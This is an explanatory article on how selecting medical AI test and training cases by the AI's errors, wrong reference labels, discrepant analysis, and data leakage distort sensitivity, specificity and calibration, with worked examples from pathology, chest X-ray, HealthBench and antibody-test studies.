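An AI "error" means that the AI disagreed with the slide's label, but sometimes the label is wrong. Suppose 20 of 1,000 slides have the wrong label, and the AI gives the true diagnosis on 95% of slides, whether or not the label is right. It disagrees with 49 of the 980 correct labels and 19 of the 20 wrong ones. Of these 68 apparent errors, 19 (28%) are errors in the label.

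Picking the AI's apparent errors therefore raises the share of wrong labels from 2% to 28%. Even a perfect model would score only 72% on the 68 slides, because its correct answers on the 19 mislabeled slides would be marked wrong. The share of wrong labels grows as the AI improves. If the AI is right 99% of the time, about two-thirds of its apparent errors are label errors.

Real labels can be worse than this. *Detection of protozoan and helminth parasites in concentrated wet mounts of stool* (Mathison, Knight and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI that looks for parasites in microscope scans of stool samples. The labels were the routine results from the laboratories that had supplied the samples. In 103 scans, the AI reported at least one organism that was not on the label. The researchers confirmed at least one of these additional organisms in 84 of the 103. If someone had collected these scans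 as examples of false alarms, most of them would have contained a correct detection.

Wrong labels also distort the score on the full test set. Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies*, derive the size of the error for the case in which the AI and the labels make their mistakes independently. For sensitivity it is:

shortfall = (share of all slides that are benign but labelled cancer) × (true sensitivity + true specificity − 1) ÷ (share of all slides labelled cancer)

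Suppose 20% of slides show cancer, and the labels catch 95% of the cancers but also mark 2% of the benign slides as cancer. Then 20.6% of all slides are labeled cancer, and 1.6% of all slides are benign but labeled cancer. Measured against these labels, an AI with a true sensitivity and specificity of 96% appears to have a sensitivity of 89%, a loss of about 7 points (1.6% × 0.92 ÷ 20.6%). *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* (Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson, 1999) cites a more extreme hypothetical test, whose true sensitivity of 98% would appear to be 67.1%.

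### Re-reading only the disagreements

So developers have good reason to want the labels corrected. The method that requires the least work is to have experts re-read only the slides on which the AI and the label disagree, change the labels the experts reject, and recalculate the score. Statisticians call this discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution.

Suppose the AI agrees with the label on 920 of 1,000 slides. Experts re-read the other 80 and agree with the AI on 30 of them. The developer counts those 30 as correct and reports 95% accuracy instead of 92%.

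All 30 corrections may be right, but nobody has re-read the 920 agreements. On some of those slides the AI and the label are both wrong, but each still counts as a success. If there are 20 such slides, the AI is right on 930, or 93%. If there are 40, it is right on 910, fewer than the original 920. Assuming the experts make no mistakes, the revised score is closer to the truth when there are fewer than 15 wrong agreements, and the original score is closer when there are more. The developer can't tell which score is closer without re-reading some of the agreements.

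Cases where the AI and pathologists agree on a wrong answer are likely to be concentrated among difficult slides. Subtil and colleagues note that two tests may both detect severe cases more easily than mild ones, so they tend to miss the same patients. An AI trained on pathologists' labels may also repeat their mistakes.

The revised score can never be lower than the original, because re-reading can turn disagreements into agreements but leaves existing agreements unchanged. The FDA's 2007 *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* notes that settling the disagreements by coin toss would also raise the score. In the example above, coin tosses would settle about 40 of the 80 slides in the AI's favor and produce a score of 96%, one point higher than the experts' re-reading did.

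The guidance works through an example with 220 people, 51 of whom have the disease. A new test and an older, imperfect test agree on 211 people. For the nine disagreements, a reference standard matches the new test in eight. The example also gives the reference standard's results for the other 211 people, which a real study of this kind would not have. These results show that both tests missed the same six people with the disease and wrongly flagged the same person without it.

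| How the new test is scored | Positives found | Negatives cleared | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the older test | 40 of 44 (90.9%) | 171 of 176 (97.2%) | 95.9% |
| After settling only the disagreements | 45 of 46 (97.8%) | 174 of 174 (100%) | 99.5% |
| Against the reference standard for everyone | 44 of 51 (86.3%) | 168 of 169 (99.4%) | 96.4% |

The new test's true sensitivity is 86.3%. Comparing it with the older test already overstated this, and settling the disagreements between the two tests raised the estimate further, to 97.8%.

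The FDA therefore tells companies not to use results revised in this way to estimate sensitivity, specificity or agreement. It objects in particular that the new test's results partly determine which cases are re-tested, and so partly determine the answers it is judged against. Companies may still re-test the cases where the two tests disagree and report those results separately. The re-tests can show which test is right more often, but not by how much. For an unbiased estimate, the FDA wants companies to also apply a true reference standard to at least some of the cases where the tests agree.

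This is also the majority view in the statistical literature. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review of ways to evaluate a test without a perfect standard, reports that experts typically advise against discrepant analysis because its estimates are biased. Hawkins and colleagues agree that it always pushes the estimates up, but point out that the unrevised figures are usually too low, so the revised ones are not always further from the truth. Subtil and colleagues found discrepant analysis preferable in some scenarios, but a developer rarely knows enough about the errors in the labels to tell whether a particular study fits one of them.

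Hawkins and colleagues' remedy is to also re-test a random sample of the specimens on which the new test and the imperfect standard agree. In their hypothetical example, 3,000 specimens undergo both tests, which gives four combinations of results. A perfect test then checks 200 random specimens from each combination. The new test's sensitivity is 90% against the imperfect standard and 95.6% after the correction, give or take 1.4 points. Re-testing all the disagreements and none of the agreements would have given 98.6%, which is too high but closer to the corrected figure than 90% is. The method needs 800 re-tests, while a direct comparison of the new test with the perfect one would need about 1,450 specimens for the same precision.

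For the 1,000 slides, experts could re-read the 80 disagreements together with 100 random agreements, without knowing which were which. If they find that two of the 100 agreements are wrong, then about 18 of all 920 agreements are probably wrong, and the AI's estimated accuracy is 93.2%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 88% to 95%, because the estimate relies on only two wrong agreements.

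Researchers still use discrepant analysis. Mathison and colleagues first reported that their parasite-detection AI had found the expected organism in 250 of 265 cases, or 94.3%. After investigating the disagreements, they reported 472 of 477, or 98.9%. The two percentages are hard to compare because the first counts slides and the second counts organisms. The AI had also found most of the added organisms itself, so these were almost certain to count as correct detections. Most organisms that both the AI and the original laboratory had missed were not counted.

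Mathison and colleagues also retested some of the samples the AI had failed on. If neither the AI nor a person could find the expected organism in a scan, but a person found it on a fresh slide from the same sample, the researchers prepared and scanned another slide. This was reasonable, since a drop of stool may not contain the parasite, but they did not require the AI's successes to be repeated. They published the results from before and after the retests, so readers can use the earlier ones.

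*Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a study of a test for infections in joint fluid, handled the problem more cautiously. Its researchers ran additional tests on the disputed samples and reported the results, but did not change the sensitivity and specificity.

### Health questions that language models fail

Developers of language models openly select test questions by error. Once most models score well on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, it no longer separates them, so developers keep the questions that current models get wrong. OpenAI did something similar with HealthBench, which scores a model's replies in realistic health conversations, by picking a subset, HealthBench Hard, that was difficult for the models of the time. OpenAI has published scores for seven of its models, all now old, on the full benchmark, on HealthBench Hard and on HealthBench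 Consensus, a version that at least two physicians validated.

| Model | HealthBench | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 59.8 | 31.6 | 92.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 57.6 | 30.0 | 90.0 |
| o4-mini | 50.1 | 17.5 | 91.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 42.5 | 10.8 | 82.6 |
| o1 | 41.8 | 7.9 | 91.5 |
| o3-mini | 37.8 | 4.0 | 91.1 |
| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 0.0 | 88.7 |

The Hard scores are about 28 to 34 points lower than the full scores. GPT-4o's score of 0.0 doesn't mean that all its health advice was useless.

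The argument for such a set is that it leaves room for improvement and can separate the models' scores. Six of the seven models score within about four points of each other on Consensus but are up to 32 points apart on the Hard subset. But the full benchmark separates those six almost as well, with a range of 28 points.

The argument against this selection is that it disadvantages the models whose errors determined it. In the earlier example, models A and B were each right on 900 of 1,000 slides. If the slides are replaced with questions and a developer keeps every question that at least one model got wrong, 150 remain, and each model gets 50 of them right, or 33%. A third model, C, is also right on 900 of the original 1,000. Of its 100 errors, it shares 50 with A and 50 with B, including 25 that all three models share. C therefore gets 75 of the 150 right, or 50%. It appears to be a clear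 advance, but it scores higher only because its errors were not used to select the questions.

The selection can still skew comparisons between models that weren't used to pick the cases. If the developer keeps only the 100 cases that model A got wrong, a closely related model that repeats 80 of those errors scores 20%, while an unrelated model of the same overall quality may score 90%. Faulty questions add to the problem, because a question that every model fails may have a wrong answer key or, in a benchmark like HealthBench, a grading criterion that many doctors would dispute.

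OpenAI's figures allow a rough check of whether selecting cases by error favors newer models. The two gpt-oss models came out a few months after HealthBench, so their mistakes can't have influenced the choice of conversations, whereas those of the older models may have. On the full benchmark, gpt-oss-20b is 0.7 points ahead of o1, and on the Hard subset it is 2.9 points ahead. The larger gpt-oss-120b trails o3 by 2.2 points on the full benchmark and by 1.6 on the Hard subset. Both newer models do relatively better on the Hard subset, as selection by error would predict, but the shifts are small enough to be chance, and all seven models rank in the same order on both sets.

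The ranking of the seven models does change on Consensus, the version that physicians validated, where gpt-oss-120b drops from second to fifth and gpt-oss-20b from fourth to last. Picking cases by difficulty affected these models' ranking less than switching to Consensus did.

The comparison also becomes harder to interpret over time, because the conversations that were difficult for models in early 2025 may not be the ones that are difficult for newer models. LLM Stats' *HealthBench Hard*, a public leaderboard last updated in June 2026, still listed gpt-oss-120b in second place with a score of 30.0. That model dates from August 2025, so it probably ranks second because the list includes few newer models.

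## What happens when difficult cases are added to the training data?

Developers also use the cases an AI gets wrong to train its next version. The new version often does better on similar cases, but the added cases change the probabilities it assigns, and collecting them can unintentionally make the test set easier.

### How difficult cases get into the training data

Most training slides are easy, and an AI gains little from more of them. In hard-example mining, developers search for the examples that still cause errors. *A bag of tricks for real-time Mitotic Figure detection* (2025) describes this for software that finds dividing cells and can mistake fragments of dead cells for them. The developers ran the software on areas already labelled as dead tissue or debris, where dividing cells cannot occur. Every detection there was therefore a false alarm, and the developers added these to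 the training data as negative examples. In *Sequential Hard Mining* (2025), the developers kept the same examples but changed how often each was used in training. After each training round, they made misclassified examples more likely to be drawn in the next round and the others less likely.

Active learning applies a similar idea when experts have time to label only a few images. The experts label the ones the AI is least certain about. According to *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets* (2026), this can make an AI perform almost as well as if every image had been labelled, but it relies on the AI's estimate of its own uncertainty. An image that the AI gets wrong with high confidence may never reach an expert.

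Other difficult cases come from users. *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology* describes a tool that let pathologists, during routine work, mark regions as correctly or incorrectly classified. When a second survey showed that their confidence in the tool was still below target, the developers retrained it on regions the pathologists had marked.

### Thresholds and probabilities

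Suppose a training set contains 200 difficult cancers and 400 benign look-alikes, the same ratio as in routine work, and the AI can't tell the two groups apart. The best probability of cancer it can give any of these slides is 200 out of 600, or 33%. If the developer adds 800 look-alikes, the figure drops to 200 out of 1,400, or 14%. If the developer adds 400 difficult cancers instead, it rises to 600 out of 1,000, or 60%. In routine work, the correct probability is still 33%.

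At a threshold of 25%, the original AI flags all 600 slides. After training on the extra look-alikes, it flags none, which avoids 400 false alarms but misses 200 cancers. At a threshold of 50%, the original AI flags none, but after training on the extra cancers, it flags them all. A real AI can partly distinguish cancers from look-alikes, so the change is smaller. At a fixed threshold, extra look-alikes still tend to raise specificity and lower sensitivity, and extra subtle cancers tend to do the reverse.

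The size of the shift follows from Bayes' theorem if probabilities are written as odds:

odds the AI learns = odds in practice × (growth in cancers ÷ growth in benign slides)

The odds of cancer for these slides are 200 to 400, or 0.5. Tripling the look-alikes divides the odds by three, to 0.17, or a probability of 14%.

If the developer had tripled all the benign slides, multiplying the AI's odds by three for every slide would restore the right probabilities. But because only the look-alikes have tripled, this correction would make the probabilities for ordinary slides too high. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) found a similar limit in five non-image datasets. The correction worked when researchers had removed cases from the larger class at random, but failed when they had enlarged the smaller class with synthetic cases made by blending real ones. Like hand-picked difficult slides,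 these synthetic cases change what the class looks like as well as how common it is.

Adding difficult cases to the training data makes the AI lose calibration, the agreement between its predicted probabilities and how often the disease is present. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, measured this on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients. They trained models to predict outcomes such as diabetes or death in intensive care, first on the original data and then on data balanced to have equal numbers of patients with and without the outcome. Balancing lowered the AUC by only 0.002 to 0.01, depending on the method. It worsened the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, raising it by 0.029 to 0.080. For scale, if 7% of patients have an outcome, giving every patient a 7% risk produces a Brier score of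 0.065.

*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of synthetic balancing, cites simulations in which balancing improved the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity only as much as moving the threshold did. Recalibrating the model afterwards did not always correct its probabilities. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) examined 30 medical image classification tasks and found that a difference in prevalence between development and use can worsen calibration and make the chosen threshold unsuitable. It recommends recalibrating the AI to the prevalence expected where it will be used.

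The balancing studies repeated, removed or blended existing cases, so the models had no new patients to learn from. New difficult slides, however, may show patterns that were missing from the training data, in which case retraining can do more than move the threshold.

### Three retraining experiments

Han, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *A Candidate Verification Gate for Reducing False-Positive Staging*, retrained software that finds pressure ulcers in photographs. They collected photographs without ulcers, including healthy skin and red or round objects such as tomatoes, and looked for areas that the software wrongly flagged. They then retrained one copy of the software on its 1,340 existing ulcer photographs and another on the same photographs plus 533 of the ulcer-free ones. All versions used the same threshold.

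| Version | Normal-skin images with a false alarm | Ulcers found |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 268 of 1,138 (23.6%) | 107 of 110 |
| Retrained on ulcers only | 321 of 1,138 (28.2%) | 107 of 110 |
| Retrained on ulcers and negatives | 62 of 1,138 (5.4%) | 106 of 110 |

Extra training did not by itself reduce the false alarms, as the version retrained on ulcers alone shows. A higher threshold would not have achieved the same result either. Doubling the original software's threshold reduced the share of normal images with a false alarm only to 12.4%, and in a larger set of 311 ulcers it cut the number found from 280 to 254. The effect on missed ulcers is less certain, because the software had already trained on all the ulcer photographs in the test. The single lost ulcer in the table is also a net figure. The retrained version missed three ulcers that the original had found and found two that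 the original had missed.

The benefit may not extend to other kinds of look-alikes. To reject false detections, Han and colleagues trained a separate filter on the same kinds of negatives. It removed most false alarms on normal skin but accepted 122 of 147 diabetic foot ulcers as pressure ulcers.

In *Semi-supervised learning for automated perineural invasion detection*, Alkhan, Lynch and colleagues (2026) trained AI to find places where cancer has grown around or into a nerve. They started with 262 pathology slides and added 90 that an earlier model had labelled. They reviewed the labels by hand and added more examples of benign structures that the AI had mistaken for invasion, such as small blood vessels and scar-like tissue around pancreatic tumours. They tested four systems on 45 slides of colon, prostate and pancreatic cancer. The two in the table, Virchow-2 and UNI, build on networks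 already trained on large collections of pathology slides. The other two build on networks trained on general photographs, and they did much worse.

| System | False alarms per slide | Sensitivity | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow-2, before | 5.64 | 81.4% | 0.718 |
| Virchow-2, after | 2.51 | 83.5% | 0.872 |
| UNI, before | 2.22 | 80.9% | 0.807 |
| UNI, after | 3.42 | 87.4% | 0.846 |

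Virchow-2 found more invasion and raised fewer false alarms. A version trained with the extra slides but without the hand-picked benign structures raised 3.80 false alarms per slide, so the larger training set accounts for more than half of the reduction and the benign structures for the rest. UNI found more invasion but also raised more false alarms. Lowering its threshold would have had a similar effect, but its average precision, which summarises positive predictive value across thresholds, also increased, so UNI probably did improve somewhat.

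However, Virchow-2 became worse at recognising nerves. Its F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, fell from 0.832 to 0.756. The researchers say they added the benign structures because of Virchow-2's false alarms in pancreatic tissue, which they seem to have counted on the test slides. If so, the test set influenced the training data, and the improvement on new slides could be smaller than reported.

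Drawing negative examples from more scans does not always help. *Inter-Slice Representation Outweighs Bounding-Box Supervision Extent in Lightweight 2.5D Pulmonary Nodule Detection* tested software that looks for nodules, small growths in the lung, on CT scans. The researchers compared background images from scans that contained nodules with the same number from all scans, including those without nodules. False alarms across 267 scans rose from 14,150 with the first set to 17,572 with the second, although the researchers had expected them to fall. However, the researchers used ordinary background images and did not pick them for their resemblance to nodules.

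### When the test set loses its difficult cases

Difficult slides are scarce, so a developer who wants more for training may take them from the test pool. Suppose that pool has 1,000 cancers, of which 100 are difficult, and the AI finds 98% of the ordinary cancers and 80% of the difficult ones, as in the earlier example. It finds 882 + 80 = 962, so its sensitivity is 96.2%. The developer then moves 80 of the difficult cancers to the training set, whether or not the AI found them. This leaves 920 cancers in the test pool, only 20 of them difficult. The same AI, without retraining, finds 882 + 16 = 898 of these, so its measured sensitivity rises to 97.6%.

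Depleting the test set can also hide real progress. Suppose that training on the 80 slides raises the AI's sensitivity on difficult cancers from 80% to 90%. Its overall sensitivity in routine work would rise by one point, from 96.2% to 97.2%. On the depleted test set, it would rise only from 97.6% to 97.8%, because the AI would detect just two more of the 20 difficult cancers left there. A developer who compared sensitivity in routine work before the training (96.2%) with sensitivity on the depleted test set after it (97.8%) would report a gain of 1.6 points instead of 1.0.

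Walhagen, Bengtsson and colleagues (2022) provide figures for a similar effect in *AI-based prostate analysis system trained without human supervision to predict patient outcome*. Their AI predicts from a small sample of prostate tissue whether the cancer will return or spread. They discarded samples for which a first model's prediction differed strongly from the patient's actual outcome, because a sample only 0.6 mm wide may not represent the whole tumour. This reduced the test set from 1,731 samples to 1,529. The final AI had an AUC of 0.79 on the full test set and 0.93 on the reduced one. The AUC of the pathologists' grading, which had not influenced the selection, rose only from 0.81 to 0.84.

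Walhagen and colleagues reported both results and acknowledged that they might have removed difficult samples as well as unrepresentative ones. They dropped the samples instead of moving them to the training set, and they used a related model's errors to select them, so the effect was probably larger than if a pathologist had picked samples for their difficulty.

### A prostate study that took its test cases from an earlier period

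Chatrian, Colling and colleagues (2021) planned their study, *Artificial intelligence for advance requesting of immunohistochemistry in diagnostically uncertain prostate biopsies*, to avoid depletion. Their AI predicts whether a pathologist will need immunohistochemistry, an additional antibody stain, to diagnose a biopsy. They trained it on 219 slides for which pathologists at a hospital in Oxford had requested the stain between September 2019 and March 2020, plus 80 control slides without a request. An audit found that these pathologists requested the stain in about 40% of cases. If the researchers had drawn their validation cases from the remaining biopsies from those months, few would have needed the stain.

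They therefore selected 100 consecutive cases from early 2019, before they began collecting the annotated training cases, to avoid, they said, diluting the case mix. Nine cases had not been scanned, which left 91 cases with 222 slide images. Three pathologists then decided which images would need the stain, without seeing the original decisions. The control slides also came from the 2019 workload, so the separation in time is clearest for the difficult slides.

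The AI was right on 99% of slides in cross-validation, in which developers repeatedly train on one part of the data and test on the rest. On the consecutive cases, it agreed with one pathologist 97.9% of the time, another 76.4% and the third 67.4%, an average of 81%. The pathologists agreed with one another on only 61 to 64% of the images, so no AI could have matched all three.

The drop from 99% to 81% has several possible causes. The cross-validation data combined slides that had needed the stain with selected controls, while the consecutive cases included everything in between. The labels in the first set came from one pathologist's decision in practice, and those in the second came from three later opinions. Chatrian and colleagues also split the training data by slide, and because the 299 slides came from 241 patients, some patients could have had slides on both sides of the split.

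### Patients and laboratories on both sides

A prostate biopsy often produces 10 to 12 tissue samples, so moving one difficult slide to the training set can leave several slides from the same patient in the test set. These slides have the same tissue characteristics as the training slide and were often stained with the same batch. An AI can then score well partly by using these similarities, which will not help with new patients. This is a form of data leakage, in which information about the test cases reaches the AI during training.

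Bussola, Maggio and colleagues (2019) measured the effect in *AI slipping on tiles* by splitting the same image tiles in two ways, once at random and once with all of a patient's tiles kept on the same side of the split. The table gives cross-validated accuracy for one of their classifiers.

| Task | Tiles split at random | Patients kept together |
|---|---|---|
| Benign or malignant breast tumour | 99.5% | 87.0% |
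| Eight types of breast tumour | 95.9% | 67.9% |
| Heart failure or not | 98.0% | 92.7% |
| Which of 11 organs | 99.9% | 99.8% |

Leakage could barely raise the score for telling organs apart because that task is so easy. It mattered most for distinguishing the eight tumour types, probably because the 82 patients provided only about ten examples of each, and recognising a patient also reveals the tumour type. Other papers often cite the researchers' summary that leakage can inflate scores by "up to 41%". That figure matches the relative increase from 67.9% to 95.9%, a rise of 28 percentage points.

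The effect can be much smaller when fewer patients overlap. In *Tumor-area mitosis proportion as an image-derived mitotic phenotype*, a study of lung cancer slides, 67 of 478 patients appeared in both the training and test sets. The AUC was 0.92 with this overlap and 0.89 after the researchers retrained the AI without it.

At the other extreme, Ebbert and Della Corte (2025), in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, trained some classifiers on part of a prostate slide and tested them on other patches of the same slide. They trained others on eight slides and tested them on a ninth. Grading accuracy was 19.9 to 26.9 percentage points higher when the training and test patches came from the same slide, depending on which of seven pathology networks supplied the image features. They used only nine slides, but the features also correctly predicted which slide a patch came from 81 to 90% of the time, compared with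 11% by chance.

*Does the Quantum Layer Help?*, a study of brain scans, shows that leakage inflated accuracy only on images that had a copy in the training data or came from a patient who was also in it. Removing the leakage lowered accuracy by about 3 to 8 points in most of the models, but accuracy on the other images barely changed.

Even when the training and test sets share no patients, they can contain slides from the same laboratory. Each laboratory's stains and scanner leave recognisable traces, and if one hospital supplies most of the difficult cancers, an AI can learn to associate that hospital's colours with cancer. Its score will then be too high on test slides from the same hospital. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) examined public test sets for AI that answers questions about slides, checking whether patients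 or hospitals overlapped with the training data. In one benchmark, 83.1% of the test patients were also in the training set. Another had no patients in common, but every test patient came from a hospital that had also supplied training slides.

Zhang and colleagues cite Howard and colleagues, who could identify the source hospital from standard slides with an AUC of up to 0.998. Howard's group proposed preserved-site cross-validation, which keeps all slides from one hospital on the same side of each split. Sometimes the data can't even be split by patient. For example, *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* points out that a public collection of 1,224 oral cancer images from 230 patients has no patient identifiers. Readers often can't tell whether leakage affected a paper's results. *Reproducibility of deep learning in digital pathology whole slide image analysis* found that none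 of the papers it examined gave enough detail to check.

### Which comparison shows a real improvement?

Retraining on difficult cases improves an AI if the new version does better on new patients with the routine case mix and the old version could not have matched it with a different threshold. Suppose the invented AI's retrained version has 97.2% sensitivity and 94.5% specificity in routine work, compared with 96.2% and 95.9% before. With the bell-curve scores assumed earlier, lowering the old version's threshold would produce the same two figures, so the retraining has not improved the AI.

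A fair comparison therefore uses the tuning set to set both versions to the same specificity, then measures their sensitivity on the same test slides. The developer needs to reserve those slides before anyone searches the archive for difficult cases, and to keep all other slides from the same patients out of training. Reusing the test set for many rounds of retraining creates a separate problem. If the AI will be used in other hospitals, the test slides should come from hospitals that supplied no training data.

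A third version, retrained on an equal number of extra ordinary slides, would show whether the difficulty of the added slides mattered or only their number. Alkhan and colleagues came close to this test with the version trained on the extra slides but not the hand-picked benign structures.

Evaluations should report results for ordinary and difficult slides separately, for both benign slides and cancers. When 10% of cancers are difficult, a one-point loss of sensitivity on ordinary cancers cancels out a nine-point gain on difficult ones, but a test set of only difficult cases would show just the gain.

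## How large is the distortion where it has been measured?

In studies that allow a direct comparison, choosing cases by difficulty changed the measured sensitivity of the same test by 2 to 30 percentage points. Specificity usually changed less, but few researchers have collected enough difficult disease-free cases to measure the effect well. The best evidence comes from running one test on easier and harder sets of cases from the same place, because comparisons between hospitals or published studies also reflect differences in equipment, patients and reference standards.

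### Removing the borderline samples

The closest thing to a controlled experiment is a study of blood tests, not AI. *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests* used a random sample of 4,185 residents of Tirschenreuth, a German county with a severe first wave of COVID-19. Researchers studied 856 people in detail and weighted the results to match the full sample. Their reference standard was a neutralisation test, which measures how far a blood sample can be diluted and still block half of the infection in a cell culture. Samples that still blocked half of the infection at a 20-fold dilution counted as positive.

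The researchers then deleted the 241 samples with values between 1 and 100 and recalculated the accuracy of each antibody test on the other 615. They chose this range in advance and ran the analysis only once, so they could not search for the range with the most striking result.

| Antibody test | Sensitivity, all samples | Sensitivity, clear samples only | Specificity, all samples | Specificity, clear samples only |
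|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roche, spike protein | 97.2% | 99.5% | 99.7% | 99.97% |
| Roche, nucleoprotein | 93.9% | 100% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| In-house test (ELISA) | 89.2% | 98.2% | 98.9% | 99.1% |
| YHLO | 85.3% | 95.9% | 99.4% | 99.5% |

Removing the borderline samples raised sensitivity by 2 to 11 points. The YHLO test missed 14.7% of positives in the full set but only 4.1% in the reduced one, where the Roche nucleoprotein test appeared to miss none. The published percentages imply that about two in five positive samples were borderline, and that the YHLO test detected roughly 70% of those. Its sensitivity would therefore have been about 26 points lower on a test set of only borderline positives than on one of only clear positives. For the Roche spike test, the difference would have been only about 6 points.

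Two-fifths is a large share of the positives to delete. Deleting half as many would have raised the YHLO test's sensitivity to about 89%, a gain of 4 points instead of 11.

Specificity rose by less than 0.3 percentage points for all four tests. They already classified about 99% of the negatives correctly, so they had little room to improve. But a combined version of the in-house test, which counted a sample as positive if it contained any of three antibody types, had a specificity of 95.0% both before and after the deletion. For that test, the borderline negatives were apparently no harder to classify than the clear ones.

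The reduced set resembles the samples that manufacturers had in early 2020, when they measured sensitivity on patients with symptoms and a confirmed infection, some in hospital, and specificity on blood collected before the pandemic. YHLO's stated sensitivity was 97.3%, close to the 95.9% on the clear samples and far from the 85.3% in the population. The tests licensed earlier gained the most from the deletion. The researchers suggest that manufacturers of later tests were able to use more varied samples, although a better test also has less room to improve.

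### Picked and unpicked X-rays at one hospital

Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues (2022), in *The Challenge Dataset*, made a similar comparison with AI. They worked at Trillium Health Partners, a community health system in Mississauga, Ontario, that was considering a commercial AI for sorting chest X-rays into normal and abnormal. Of the 410 images they collected, the first 250 were the most recent chest X-rays in the database. They picked the other 160 for features that might cause trouble, mostly by searching the radiologists' reports for words such as "critical finding", "unusual" or "suboptimal". For comparison, they ran the same images through three models they had trained on public X-ray collections.

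The developer of the commercial AI had reported 95.9% sensitivity and 93.4% specificity. On the hospital's 250 recent images, which nobody had picked for difficulty, the figures were 75.2% and 82.9%, or 20.7 and 10.5 points lower. A reader could mistake these gaps for the effect of hand-picking, because Sanayei and colleagues' abstract gives them next to the total of 410 images. Different equipment, different patients, a broader definition of "abnormal" or an unusually easy developer's test set could each have contributed.

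Hand-picking accounts for the further drop below 75.2%. Three of the hand-picked groups contained only abnormal X-rays: 40 with critical findings, 20 with unusual findings and 20 with a single finding. The table pools these 80 images.

| Model | Sensitivity on recent images | Sensitivity on the 80 picked images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial AI | 75.2% | 51.3% | 24 points |
| Trained on CheXpert | 70.9% | 41.3% | 30 points |
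| Trained on NIH data | 64.6% | 38.8% | 26 points |
| Trained on MIMIC-CXR | 52.8% | 28.8% | 24 points |

For the commercial AI, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly 11 to 37 points, so the drop is real but its size is uncertain. Sanayei and colleagues had planned for small groups, calculating that 19 abnormal images are enough to show that an AI with an expected sensitivity of 95% does not fall below 70%. A group that small can reveal a large weakness but can't measure it precisely. With 10 of 20 unusual findings detected, the interval for sensitivity is 27% to 73%.

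The four models' performance fell by similar amounts, which suggests that the picked images were harder in general, not just for one product. One possible reason is the X-rays with a single finding. The models only had to flag an image as abnormal, so an X-ray with several abnormalities gave them several chances to do so. If a model detects each abnormality half the time, it will flag 50% of images with one abnormality and 75% of images with two unrelated ones.

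Some of the drop may come from findings the AI was not designed to detect, rather than from harder cases. The commercial AI looks for ten kinds of abnormality in the lungs, their lining and the centre of the chest. The search terms for unusual findings included "bullet", "mastectomy" and "situs inversus" (organs on the wrong side of the body). Failing to flag a past mastectomy is not necessarily an error for this AI. The FDA's idea of a stress test covers only cases within the intended use, and a hospital that wants every abnormality flagged has a broader use in mind than the developer did.

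Images that radiologists had described as poor affected the models differently. On the 20 abnormal ones, sensitivity was higher than on the recent images for three models and about the same for the fourth. On the 20 normal ones, specificity was 8 to 22 points lower for all four. The models seem to have called poor images abnormal more readily, much as they would with a lower threshold. Each normal image counts for five points of specificity, so the exact figures mean little.

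The picked set also included 40 cases of pneumothorax, half of them with a chest drain, to check for the weakness that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had found in another AI. The commercial AI detected 12 of the 20 cases in each half. Two of the other models did better with a drain and one did better without, but chance could explain each of these differences.

If the hospital had pooled all its abnormal images, picked and unpicked, the commercial AI's sensitivity would have been about 66%, which is 30 points below the advertised 95.9%. About 21 points of that gap had appeared before anyone picked an image, so hand-picking could account for only about 9.

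### A prostate-grading AI and its panel set

The 100-case prostate set described earlier, which includes 20 benign biopsies that an expert chose for their pitfalls, more closely matches the feedback loop in pathology. Bulten, Pinckaers and colleagues (2019) drew it from a larger test set and reported their AI's results on both sets in *Automated Gleason Grading of Prostate Biopsies using Deep Learning*. The AI classifies each biopsy as benign or assigns it to one of five cancer grade groups, from 1 (least aggressive) to 5 (most aggressive). They measured its agreement with three expert pathologists by quadratic kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and which penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

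| Measure | Full test set (535 biopsies) | Panel set (100 biopsies) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on grade group (kappa) | 0.918 | 0.854 |
| AUC, cancer against benign | 0.990 | 0.984 |
| AUC, grade group 2 or higher against the rest | 0.978 | 0.904 |

The middle row is the best guide to the effect of the 20 pitfalls, because it measures how well the AI separates cancers from benign biopsies. That measure fell by only 0.006, and the AI still ranked nearly all of these look-alikes below the cancers. Its training may have helped, since Bulten and colleagues had added examples from difficult benign areas and saw it get better at telling benign, inflamed and cancerous tissue apart. With just 20 benign biopsies in the set, a few different choices could have produced a much larger drop, or none.

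The AUC for the higher grades fell by 0.074, but the pitfalls are probably not the main reason. The same expert had also selected equal numbers of cancers from each grade group, about 16 from each. The "rest" in the bottom row therefore consisted of 20 benign biopsies and about 16 group 1 cancers, which are harder to separate from group 2 than benign tissue is. If the AI ranked a higher-grade cancer above a benign biopsy 99.5% of the time but above a group 1 cancer only 80% of the time, the AUC would be 0.91 with the panel's mix and 0.97 if the rest were 85% benign biopsies and 15% group 1 cancers. Balancing the grades can thus lower the AUC even when nobody picks the harder cancers within each grade.

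A second set from the same source also casts doubt on the drop in kappa. *Artificial intelligence assistance significantly improves Gleason grading of prostate biopsies by pathologists* used 60 more biopsies from the full test set. The same expert chose 10 benign ones to cover a broad range of tissue patterns, and the other 50 were again balanced by grade. The AI's kappa was 0.918 on the full set and 0.905 on these 60, a drop of 0.013, compared with 0.064 for the first set, which was built in almost the same way. The first 20 benign biopsies may have been harder than the next 10, or chance may explain most of the difference.

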